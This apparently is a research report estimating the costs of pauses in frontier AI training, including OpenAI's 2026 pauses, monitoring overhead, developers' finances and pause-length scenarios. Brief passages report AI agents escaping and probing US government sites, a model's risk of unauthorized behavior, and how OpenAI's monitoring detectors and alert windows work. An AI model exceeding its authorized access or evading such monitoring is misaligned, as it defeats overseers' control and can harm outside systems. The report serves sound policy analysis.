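OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from September 20, the day of the escape, to October 1. But the wider halt may have lasted only six days, since Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision came within hours of a disclosure on September 25.

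### Whether the freed machines served customers

There is no public account of whether OpenAI used the freed machines to serve customers. It had good reason to, because in September it was so short of capacity that it froze new subscriptions to its most expensive plan.

Heath reported that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety, which suggests that some of the machines went to that work. Others may have sat idle while engineers rebuilt the systems around them. Switching machines to serving customers for two weeks might also not have been worth the effort, particularly if OpenAI hoped to resume training sooner.

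The subscription freeze is weak evidence that OpenAI could not easily move machines from research to customers. It came between the two pauses, weeks after OpenAI had said that many research jobs were still on hold. If the machines for those jobs had been available, OpenAI could presumably have used them to serve more subscribers. But by September the jobs may have resumed, or OpenAI may have moved the machines and still had too few.

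### What the pauses may have cost

OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This includes both engineering work and lost training time, and OpenAI did not say how much was due to each. The only dollar figure is for investigating the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI would have had to do even without a pause. Experts told Fortune that the computing used in the investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

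The table gives a rough cost for the paused capacity, found by multiplying the length of each pause by the monthly estimates earlier in this report. By those estimates, OpenAI's final training runs use an average of $200 million to $700 million of computing a month, and all its research uses $2.1 billion to $3.1 billion.

| Pause and capacity stopped | Length | Cost of the capacity, $ million |
|---|---|---|
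| Summer, final training runs only | 14 days | 90–320 |
| September, final training runs only | 6–11 days | 40–250 |
| September, all research compute | 6–11 days | 410–1,120 |

The last row is an upper limit because the September pause applied only to OpenAI's most capable models. The summer figure could be too low if the pause interrupted a period of heavy training. In the earlier example of a developer that does all its final training in three months of the year, the two weeks would cost about $370 million even under the low assumptions. The summer figure could also be too high because the pause covered RL but not pretraining. Lee's estimate for the September pause is only about $15 million over 11 days because it assumes just 50,000 idle chips.

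Even if the highest figures are right, the two pauses together tied up about $1.4 billion of computing, less than 3% of the $50 billion OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. Any work the machines did for customers or safety researchers would reduce the loss. OpenAI could afford the computing cost of pauses this long.

### The lasting cost of monitoring

OpenAI also took on monitoring work that continued after training resumed. Its new system uses detectors that inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token. The detectors pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which need more computing and examine what the model has done and why. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to stop the work. A developer with this system should therefore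 expect some brief unplanned stops even when there is no wider pause.

The August rules require monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that use tools, by models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol. They also cover all other tool use by Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute being monitored, though the amount varies considerably between jobs.

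The 20% increase applies to the computing being monitored, not to all of OpenAI's computing. In the earlier illustration, 80 of every 100 machines doing RL generate attempts at tasks, and the other 20 update the model. Monitoring the 80 would take another 16 machines. A developer with no machines to spare would have to do about 14% less RL.

OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its computing it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the monitored inference amounted to a tenth of its research compute, monitoring would cost $42 million to $62 million a month and would exceed the estimated cost of the summer pause within two to five months. An OpenAI spokesperson said the cost came from internal research and that the company would not pass it on to customers.

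This overhead is separate from the monthly cost of idle machines, because a developer could add the same monitoring without pausing, or pause without improving its safeguards. But if governments allowed training to resume only under stricter rules, the overhead would be part of the policy's total cost and could last much longer than the pause.

OpenAI has adopted or proposed other lasting requirements. It no longer allows live internet access during frontier training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Such a rule would probably cost more in staff time and waiting than in computing. If the documents took two weeks to prepare and the machines stood idle, each run would begin with a pause as long as the one in the summer. A developer could avoid most of that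 delay by preparing the documents while an earlier run was still going.

### What happened to the release schedule

OpenAI still released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, soon after the summer pause. It had launched by September 11, when Siddiqui reported that heavy use of the model was straining OpenAI's capacity. Altman had said in August that OpenAI still expected to release models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. A model close to release has already been through most of its training, so a short pause might not affect revenue until months later, when the effect would be hard to separate from those of other changes.

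On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI said it was delaying its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorized behavior. The pause apparently did not cause the delay, since this problem could have held up the release even if training had never stopped. But the pause may have prolonged the delay if OpenAI needed more training to correct the model.

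OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to Reuters. Customers instead got GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, two to six weeks later. If GPT-6.2 was better than GPT-6.1, some of that time was not wasted. OpenAI says its stricter safety requirements are slowing releases, but it has not said how many days either pause added or how much revenue it lost.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, says that halting training and evaluation made the company lose ground to competitors, or at least risked doing so, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The same post calls for shared rules, so OpenAI had a reason to stress the disadvantage of stopping alone. The claim is still plausible, because Anthropic said in August that its own safeguards were good enough for it to carry on, so OpenAI's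 closest rival kept working while OpenAI stopped.

### What these cases say about longer pauses

OpenAI's experience is a fairly good guide to other short pauses by a single company. A developer can stop its riskiest work and keep serving customers, but restarting research may take longer than the pause itself. OpenAI's experience is a much poorer guide to an industry-wide pause lasting months, and multiplying its costs to estimate the cost of such a pause would be misleading.

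Some of the monthly cost would probably fall as a pause went on, because restarting takes about the same effort after two weeks as after three months, and a developer has more time to put its machines to other work. OpenAI's pauses were to last until its safeguards passed their tests, so it could not have promised the machines to an outside customer for any fixed period. A government pause with a set end date would make such contracts easier.

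Other losses would grow in a longer pause. In the summer and September, OpenAI's engineers had urgent security work to do, and its researchers could expect to resume training soon. After six months, the security work might be finished and some researchers might have left. Customers who hardly notice when a release is a month late might leave if OpenAI released no better model for a year and a competitor had one.

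The shortage of capacity matters even more, because it meant OpenAI could have sold the freed computing in September without much effect on the price. An industry-wide pause would leave every developer looking for buyers at once.

Competition works in the other direction, because the competitive cost that OpenAI complains of would mostly disappear if its rivals stopped too.

Short pauses may also become a regular expense. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops. Three weeks after training resumed, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to KSL. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, within little more than two months. A developer that expected to stop this often could keep a queue of customers' batch jobs and run them whenever research machines came free.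 It would earn less than it could from a permanent service, but it would not have to find new customers for each pause.

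## Whether stopping training would save the developers money

OpenAI complained about the cost of its pauses, but Hsiao suggested that a coordinated slowdown could save developers some of the money they spend competing with each other. Anthropic's stock-market filing and leaked accounts from OpenAI give a rough idea of how much they could save.

### The accounts without research compute

Epoch AI broke down Anthropic's 2025 finances using projections that The Information reported that December. Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion and expenses of $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research compute, $2.7 billion for inference and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. With the same revenue and no spending on research compute, its loss would have fallen from $5.2 billion to $1.1 billion.

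Two smaller Chinese developers in Epoch AI's data would also have lost money even if they had spent nothing on research compute. MiniMax's loss in the first nine months of 2025 would have fallen from $261 million to $119 million, and Z.ai's loss in the first half of the year would have fallen from $285 million to $102 million.

Anthropic's projection was too optimistic. Its draft filing showed an operating loss of more than $8 billion for 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). Part of the difference may be depreciation, which the projection left out. If research compute did cost $4.1 billion, removing it would still have left a loss of about $4 billion.

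By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's operating loss was only $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The table below assumes, as before, that research took 50% to 74% of Anthropic's compute in 2026.

OpenAI has not published a filing, but Zitron obtained its audited accounts for 2025. *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026) lists the company's revenue as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development, more than the earlier estimate of $8 billion for its research compute. The table uses both figures.

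| $ billion | Revenue | Operating loss | Research compute | Result without research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 (projection) | 4.5 | 5.2 | 4.1 | −1.1 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.1 | 20.9 | 8.0 to 10.6 | −12.9 to −10.3 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 16.3 | 0.7 | 4.5 to 6.6 | +3.8 to +5.9 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 0.6 | 4.9 to 7.2 | +4.3 to +6.6 |

Research compute accounts for all of Anthropic's recent operating loss but at most half of OpenAI's loss in 2025. OpenAI would have lost $1.7 billion that year even if it had spent nothing on research and development, including researchers' pay.

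A rough estimate for OpenAI in 2026 gives a similar answer. The Information reported that the company expected to burn $45 billion of cash, and Epoch AI put OpenAI's planned compute spending at about $50 billion. If research accounts for 50% to 74% of the compute spending, cutting it would save $25 billion to $37 billion, and OpenAI would still burn $8 billion to $20 billion.

These calculations subtract all research compute, but a scope 1 pause would free only about $0.5 billion to $1.6 billion of Anthropic's compute a quarter, so at best the company would roughly break even or make a small profit.

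Anthropic nearly eliminated its losses without cutting research. It spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, but only 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*. Its compute costs quadrupled in the year to that quarter, while its revenue grew nearly fifteenfold. In the first half of 2026, it also brought in $3.45 billion more cash than it spent on operations and equipment, as Tully (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Such a company has less need of the savings from a pause than one burning $45 billion a year.

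### Which costs would stop

In the last column of the table, research compute costs nothing once research stops. That is true only if the developer can cancel the capacity, resell it or use it for something that pays. Otherwise the developer still has the expense, but reports it under a different label. If Anthropic had moved $4.9 billion of machines from research to serving customers in the third quarter and gained no new revenue, it would have reported lower research spending, a higher cost of revenue and the same $567 million loss.

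A developer's profit before training costs is a poor forecast of what it would earn in a pause, because that figure leaves out the cost of the training machines, which the developer may still have to pay. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both report profitability with and without training costs, and argued that training is part of the cost of what they sell.

Most of Anthropic's capacity would be hard to cancel. Tully added up seven of its infrastructure contracts, worth $630 billion, and found that 70% of their value is non-cancellable. But in the third quarter of 2026, the company spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, about half its compute bill and slightly more than the low estimate of its research compute. Anthropic can use the same machines for research or for serving customers, so if it had stopped training, it could have moved its customers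 onto the long-term machines and given up the short-term ones. This would have saved about $1.7 billion a month once the short-term commitments ran out.

This is the best evidence in the accounts that stopping would save money, but it may soon be out of date. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. Anthropic's obligations for the following 12 months are already well above what it was spending on compute. After the switch, a pause would mostly leave it with machines it cannot return.

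Moving work between machines also costs money. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move out of SpaceX's data centers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, including redundant capacity, or 2.4 to 4 months of the SpaceX rent. A pause would make the move cheaper because Anthropic could use its own freed research machines, but recovering even the smaller sum could take months.

A developer that refused to pay for its chips would shift the loss to other companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a company set up to borrow $34.5 billion, buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. It would then cover most of what the senior lenders were still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. Investors holding another $4.5 billion of the debt have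 no such protection.

Reusing the machines looked more promising in 2026, at least for one developer. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the company could serve "billions of dollars more revenue" with the compute its employees use, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. A developer that reuses its machines still pays for them but earns income that offsets the expense. In a scope 2 pause, falling prices could eliminate most of that income.

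### How long a model keeps its customers

The main objection to the third view is that developers need new models to keep their revenue. No developer has published the figures that would settle this, such as the monthly revenue from one model before and after a rival released a better one.

Anthropic's third quarter is the closest thing to a test. Mowshowitz thinks its models fell behind in practical quality that quarter, as users disliked several versions of Opus and OpenAI's Astra made a strong impression. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%. If he is right, falling behind slowed growth considerably, but revenue still rose. He also mentions seasonal effects and customers' objections to how one model retained their data, so quality was probably not the only cause. Anthropic was also still releasing models, which it could not do for long in a pause.

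Nolan reported that price cuts that came with new model versions, together with contractual discounts, reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is about 5% of the second quarter's revenue. Anthropic might have avoided some of these cuts by releasing nothing new, but its older models would then have had to compete with cheaper and better ones.

Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, meaning that a group of customers was spending about nine times what the same group had spent a year earlier. But those customers had several new models to use during that year, so the figure is weak evidence that they would stay loyal to an old one.

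Anthropic's customers would find it easy to leave. Most of its revenue comes from customers paying for the tokens they use, and less from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it, and its five largest customers account for about a quarter, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). Losing those five would have cost Anthropic about $1.4 billion a month in the third quarter, most of what it could have saved by dropping its short-term compute.

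Suppose Anthropic stopped all its research and immediately saved $1.7 billion a month. Suppose also that its revenue would otherwise have stayed level at $5.65 billion a month, and that the cost of serving customers did not fall when some of them left. The savings would then cover a loss of up to about 30% of revenue.

| Fall in revenue each month | Month in which total losses overtake total savings |
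|---|---|
| 5% | 14th |
| 10% | 6th |
| 20% | 3rd |

A short pause could therefore improve cash flow even if customers left fairly quickly. But this assumes revenue would otherwise have stayed level, which is generous for a company growing by 47% a quarter. If a pause only stopped that growth, revenue in the third month would be about $2.6 billion lower than without one. The lost income would exceed the monthly saving, even after subtracting the cost of serving the extra customers.

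### Pausing alone and pausing together

A model's earning life is how long it earns more than it costs to serve. For a frontier model, this probably depends less on the model itself than on when a better one appears, so whether rivals have also stopped training matters a great deal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model earns $1.2 billion a month after serving costs, and that those earnings fall by 20% a month once a rival has a better model. Rivals are about to release better models, and the developer was about to release a successor that would have kept its earnings at $1.2 billion a month.

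If the developer pauses alone for six months, it earns $3.5 billion from the old model instead of the $7.2 billion the successor would have earned. It gains only if stopping saves more than $3.7 billion, or about $610 million a month. If every developer pauses, nobody releases a better model and the old one earns the full $7.2 billion, so anything the developer saves on research is a gain.

Anthropic seems to take a similar view. Mowshowitz reads its filing as saying that the company will not slow down alone, that its business plan is to have AI speed up AI development, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A joint pause would suspend the threat from rivals, so it would remove much of the reason to spend so heavily on research.

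The example leaves out the fall in prices if every developer uses its freed machines to serve customers. The model would then earn money for longer but earn less each month. In the example, a joint pause that halved the model's earnings would bring in $3.6 billion over six months, hardly better than pausing alone. Developers would gain most from a joint pause if they could also cancel the machines they no longer needed, because that would save money without pushing down prices.

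Developers would also keep competing for customers during a pause. Google, for example, could include its existing models in products that people already use, while OpenAI and Anthropic would have to win customers with lower prices or better applications. Existing models would take longer to become outdated, but any company could still lose customers to its competitors.

### Open-weight models from outside the pause

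Developers outside the pause could also shorten the time that the paused models earn money. In October 2026, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was about six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI. If Z.ai kept improving at the same pace while the frontier stood still, it would catch up in about half a year. The gap may be different for other kinds of work, and closing the last part of it could take longer if Z.ai relies on copying the newest closed models.

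In the example, suppose all the frontier developers pause for a year and an open-weight model overtakes theirs after six months. Each frontier model earns $7.2 billion in the first half of the year and $3.5 billion in the second. The total of $10.7 billion is about a quarter less than if nobody had caught up. A joint pause would therefore protect the frontier developers for about as long as their lead lasted.

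Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, a much larger gap than a half-year lead might suggest. Many customers evidently pay for more than a model's test scores, perhaps because they need reliable service or distrust Chinese suppliers. But open-weight models can take business away without earning much for the companies that make them, since anyone with suitable machines can run them. During a pause, plenty of those machines could be available to rent, which would make the models even cheaper to run.

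### Better cash flow at a less valuable company

A developer that saved money by stopping could still become worth much less, because investors have paid for models that do not exist yet. When Anthropic's shares debuted in November 2026, they opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), for a value of roughly $1.75 trillion.

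In the most favorable version of the third view, Anthropic would stop research forever, avoid all research costs and keep its revenue at the third-quarter level. It would then make an operating profit of $17 billion to $26 billion a year. At 20 times annual profit, a high price for a company that had stopped growing, it would be worth $340 billion to $530 billion. At least $1.2 trillion of its market value therefore depends on growth.

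Some of that growth could come from wider use of today's models, which a pause would not prevent. But if the whole $1.2 trillion depended on future models, a three-month delay would reduce its present value by about $28 billion, assuming investors want a return of 10% a year. Dropping the short-term compute for three months would save at most $5 billion. The delay might cost less in a joint pause, since no rival would use the time to get ahead. It might also be worth accepting if it reduced the chance of a disaster that ruined the company.

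Share prices are a rough guide to what a pause would save or cost developers. Anthropic's fell 13% between the opening and the close on its first day of trading, a drop of more than $250 billion in market value, with no news of a pause. Its accounts can also mislead, because a rise in the company's value can appear as a loss. Of its $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026, $72.4 billion arose because its convertible notes rose in value along with the company. If a pause had lowered investors' valuation of Anthropic that spring, the same accounting rule would have produced a gain.

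The fall in value would matter most to a developer that still needs investors' money. Even before its listing, Anthropic had enough cash to wait for its share price to recover. OpenAI has larger losses to reduce, but by the rough calculation for 2026 it would still burn at least $8 billion a year without research spending. It would have to raise that money from investors who could no longer expect a better model soon.

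## The total bill for pauses of different length and reach

A two-week pause at one developer would cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Stopping research training at all five leading developers for six months would cost $9 billion to $51 billion, and switching off every large AI data center for a year would cost $58 billion to $530 billion. These totals come from the earlier estimates and the formula *C*(1 − *r*) − *A*, where *C* is the carrying cost, *r* the recovery rate and *A* the avoidable costs.

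| $ billion, low to high | One developer, two weeks | Five developers, six months, inference allowed | All large AI data centers off, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity freed | 5–17% of the developer's compute | 50–74% of the five developers' compute | 10–30 gigawatts |
| Carrying cost | 0.09–0.32 | 30–64 | 63–554 |
| Recovery rate | 50% to 0% | 70% to 20% | 0% |
| Avoidable costs | 0 | 0 | 5–24 |
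| **Net cost** | **0.05–0.32** | **9–51** | **58–530** |
| Net cost per month | 0.1–0.7 | 1.5–8.6 | 4.9–44 |

The two-week case is based on OpenAI's final training runs. In the low estimate, the machines sit idle for one week and serve customers for the other, at a price that covers their cost. In the high estimate, they earn nothing. If OpenAI stopped all its research instead, the carrying cost would be $1.0 billion to $1.4 billion. A restart as slow as the one in the summer of 2026 could double any of these figures.

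The six-month estimate combines the monthly cost of all research compute with the recovery rates for freed machines. Those rates assume that inference capacity doubles, which is consistent with the low carrying cost. At the high carrying cost, capacity would nearly quadruple, the freed machines would recover almost nothing, and the net cost would exceed $60 billion. At the low carrying cost, including the income that machines already serving customers would lose to lower prices raises the net cost from $9–24 billion to $17–47 billion, although customers would benefit from those prices.

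The main unknown for the year-long shutdown is how much capacity there is. The world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the total at tens of gigawatts. The low case uses 10 gigawatts, partly because small sites would stay open. The high case uses 30, assuming that power use tripled in 2026 along with computing. Each gigawatt's cost comes from the earlier one-gigawatt bill, except that owners in the high case now switch everything off and save about 60% of their electricity costs.

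Even the high figure may understate the loss from a shutdown, because machines that were serving customers would stop too. In the Carnegie model, a new site at full capacity could earn almost $2 billion a month per gigawatt. At that rate, shutting down 10 to 30 gigawatts for a year would lose up to $240 billion to $720 billion in revenue. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would probably bear much of the loss, since together they owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

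### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from a middle estimate for each of the two larger cases and changes one input at a time. The six-month estimate is $23 billion, which assumes a carrying cost of $7.85 billion a month and a recovery rate of 51%. The shutdown estimate is $213 billion, which assumes 20 gigawatts at $889 million per gigawatt per month.

| Input | Range | Net cost, $ billion |
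|---|---|---|
| **Six months, inference allowed** | | |
| Recovery rate | 70% to 20% | 14–38 |
| Carrying cost per month | $5.0–10.7 billion | 15–31 |
| Growth of compute during the pause | None, or doubling in six months | 23–33 |
| **One-year shutdown** | | |
| Capacity switched off | 10–30 gigawatts | 107–320 |
| Construction cost per gigawatt | $30–60 billion | 161–317 |
| Equipment's loss of value per month | 1.4–2.8% | 174–266 |
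| Cost of capital per year | 6–9% | 205–229 |
| Share of the power bill saved | 90% to 0% | 210–221 |

The cost of a six-month pause depends most on the recovery rate, and therefore more on customers than on machines. Nobody has seen how customers respond when several developers double the inference they offer at the same time.

In the shutdown, the machines have no other work, so the total depends on how many there are and what they cost. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports Nvidia's figure of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, which is the upper end for construction. Electricity hardly changes the total, although it is the most visible saving when a data center shuts down.

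The cost of a two-week pause may depend more on when it starts than on any of these inputs, because developers do not spread their final training runs evenly over the year.

### How the bill changes with time

In the first weeks of a pause, a developer can cancel almost nothing and has barely begun moving machines to other work, so it loses nearly the full carrying cost.

If freed machines earned nothing for a month and then recovered 51% of their cost, they would recover an average of 26% over a two-month pause, 43% over six months and 47% over a year. Allowing for that idle month would raise the middle estimate for the six-month case from $23 billion to $27 billion.

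After a few months, Anthropic could save about $1.7 billion a month by letting its short-term compute contracts expire. The industry as a whole would save much less, because the owners of those machines would have to find other customers.

Developers could also postpone orders for unbuilt machines. But suppliers would keep delivering machines already under construction, so the number of idle machines would grow during the pause. If compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing at its recent pace through a six-month pause, their carrying cost would be 33% to 44% higher than the table's method gives, because the table holds capacity fixed.

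A pause lasting years would give almost everyone time to adjust. Five-year chip leases would expire, builders would start fewer data centers, and customers would find more uses for cheap inference, which would raise the recovery rate. The monthly cost would probably fall substantially.

The chips already installed would not last that long. If a $1 billion cluster lost 2% of its purchase price each month, it would be worth $760 million after one year, $520 million after two, and nothing after a little over four. A developer that kept its machines idle for three years to resume training would preserve only 28% of their purchase price. It would do better to use them for whatever work it could find and buy new ones when the pause ended.

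### How developers could recover lost time

A developer that keeps adding machines during a pause can make up some of the lost time afterwards. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models an 18-month scenario that ends when AI outperforms top experts. It calculates that a 12-month pause at the start would delay that endpoint by only 5.2 months.

In the scenario, compute doubles every six months whatever rules are in force, and research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every 12 months. After the pause, the developer again devotes half of its compute to research on capabilities. For a pause of *p* months, the delay in months is:

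*Delay = 12 × log₂(1 + (2^(p/12) − 1) ÷ 2^(18/12))*

The term 2^(*p*/12) − 1 measures the research the developer missed. Dividing it by 2^(18/12), or about 2.8, accounts for the developer's greater computing power at the end of the 18 months, when the same amount of research would take much less time.

The second column of the table below uses this formula. The third assumes that compute doubles only every 12 months during the pause, because developers cancel some orders, and then returns to its usual growth rate.

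| Length of pause | Delay if compute keeps doubling every six months | Delay if growth slows during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 5 days | 10 days |
| Six months | 2.4 months | 4.1 months |
| One year | 5.2 months | 8.4 months |
| Two years | 12.5 months | 17.2 months |

If compute did not grow at all during the pause, the developer would make up no time. A lasting slowdown in growth would be worse. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that the length of task AI can complete has grown in proportion to the growth of research and training compute. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. When they apply the model to OpenAI's forecast of slower spending growth late in the decade, AI that can complete month-long tasks half of the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.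 The model assumes that compute, not researchers, limits progress, so it would be too pessimistic if AI could speed up research without more chips.

Investors could lose less from a pause if the company caught up afterward. If a three-month pause delayed Anthropic's future models by only about five weeks, its market value would fall by about $11 billion instead of the $28 billion estimated earlier.

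That is probably too optimistic, because the 5.2-month figure applies only to the end of the scenario. The first new model after a 12-month pause would still arrive 12 months late, and the delay would shrink gradually with later models. A developer short of cash might not survive long enough to benefit from the shorter delays.

Recovering lost time by adding compute during a pause also costs money. If compute doubled every six months during a year-long pause and its cost rose at the same rate, the average monthly bill would be 2.2 times that of the first month. The developer could pay less if it stopped ordering machines, but it would lose more time.

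*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out that after a year, when its compute has quadrupled, a developer could also follow its original research schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half. Every model would arrive a year late, but three-eighths of the developer's compute would be free for customers or safety research.

### Why faster catch-up could weaken a long pause

A pause is cheaper if chips pile up while training is stopped, but people who want the pause to last may dislike this because whoever resumes first can then advance very quickly. The AI Futures Project has warned that compute left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff when the agreement ends.

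*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause when one is six months behind the other. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader, and this help shrinks as the gap closes. At the start of the pause, the follower would therefore need 12 months of secret training to catch up. But its compute keeps growing, so after keeping the agreement for 24 months, it could catch up with 5.74 months of secret training.

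As a pause continues, the follower needs less time to catch up by cheating, so the leader has less time to discover the cheating and respond. The two countries can compensate with closer monitoring, but neither will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive 18.9 months into the pause, when the time the follower would need to catch up falls below 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. If both countries also commit to the same verified safety research, the agreement can last 25.5 months.

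These dates depend on assumed payoffs and a made-up gap between the countries, so they are not forecasts. The direction of the effect is more convincing because it does not depend on the exact numbers, as long as chips keep arriving and a country can use them for secret training. By this reasoning, the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A would need much cheaper monitoring or slower growth in compute.

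With a limit on new chips, the follower would catch up more slowly and developers would avoid paying for more idle machines. But the limit would also keep developers from making up lost time and shift part of the bill to chipmakers and construction companies. Developers would therefore have reason to prefer a pause that lets them keep building, and governments that want the pause to last would have reason to oppose that.

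A pause can reduce the risk of catastrophe even if developers progress faster afterward to catch up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates the danger of having a powerful model in use, which grows every month, from the danger of each step to a stronger model. Developers that catch up spend less time with each powerful model. In the scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety researchers learn nothing during it. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the probability because developers spend the extra year with a much more dangerous model. The result assumes that taking steps faster does not make each one riskier, which people who worry about a sudden restart would dispute.

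### A halt to construction is a different event

A training pause and a halt to data center construction would have different costs, though the two are easy to confuse. In October 2026, Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment company BlackRock, told CNBC that if the United States had a moratorium on new data centers "we will be in a recession", according to Compute Forecast's *BlackRock’s Larry Fink Warns AI Data Center Halt Risks Recession* (2026). *Blackrock-vd:n* (Stenlund, 2026) reported that opposition to new data centers was growing before the November elections.

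A construction moratorium would immediately cut spending on builders, electrical equipment and chips. Gartner expects AI providers to spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure worldwide in 2026, so the effect on the economy could be large. A training pause would instead idle machines that developers or their landlords have already bought, and construction crews would keep working, at least at first.

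The two events could become linked if a pause lasted long enough for developers to cancel new data centers. A year-long shutdown of existing sites would probably stop most construction too, because few investors would pay for a building that nobody could use. The policy would then cause some of the recession that Fink fears.

Even so, the lost construction spending should not be added to the cost of idle machines. Money that a company does not spend on a new data center can be spent on something else, and many of the workers could eventually take other jobs. Society loses what they would have produced in the meantime. Compute Forecast also notes that the available reporting does not establish how much data center construction contributes to US growth, so Fink's warning is hard to turn into a dollar figure. Fink also has a financial interest in the question, since he has argued that AI infrastructure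 needs private capital, which is BlackRock's business.

### What happened after the 2010 drilling moratorium

Forecasts of the damage from a sudden halt can be badly wrong, as the US government's 2010 ban on deepwater drilling showed. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, the government suspended most deepwater drilling for six months. It let 591 existing deepwater wells keep producing oil, much as an AI pause could stop research but allow inference.

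Within a week, oil industry representatives warned of large job losses. A former head of Shell spoke of 50,000, and the head of a Florida investment firm predicted nearly a million over several years. The economist Joseph Mason expected about 8,200 lost jobs on the Gulf Coast and $2.1 billion in lost output, according to the Institute for Energy Research's *The Economic Cost of a Moratorium* (2010). In September, the government's report, *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), estimated a temporary loss of up to 8,000 to 12,000 jobs.

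In *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, Aldy (2014) later compared employment in coastal and inland counties. In the five Louisiana parishes that depended most on offshore drilling, employment rose by 1.2%, or about 3,000 jobs, relative to the inland counties. When he used data from 2008 to 2010 to allow for seasonal patterns, he found no clear change.

| Estimate | Change in jobs | Area |
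|---|---|---|
| Louisiana Mid-Continent Oil and Gas Association | −30,000 to −46,000 | Gulf Coast |
| Minerals Management Service | −23,000 | Gulf Coast |
| US government report, September 2010 | −8,000 to −12,000 | Gulf Coast |
| Mason | −8,200 | Gulf Coast |
| Aldy, after the event | 0 to +3,000 | Five Louisiana parishes |

The early forecasts were too high partly because they assumed that rig owners would dismiss their crews. The government found that 41 of the 46 rigs were still in the Gulf in September and that only about 2,000 of 9,700 rig workers would lose their jobs or leave the region. Companies gave many skilled workers maintenance work because they expected drilling to resume soon and thought these workers would be expensive to replace. AI developers would have much the same reasons to keep their researchers through a short pause.

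Drilling companies also had to keep paying for idle rigs because they had long leases. The government estimated that their spending over six months would fall 40%, from $4.82 billion to $2.87 billion. The owner of an idle AI data center would save only 2% to 7% of its carrying cost. A similar ban would therefore hurt an AI developer more than it hurt a drilling company, but would take less business from the developer's suppliers.

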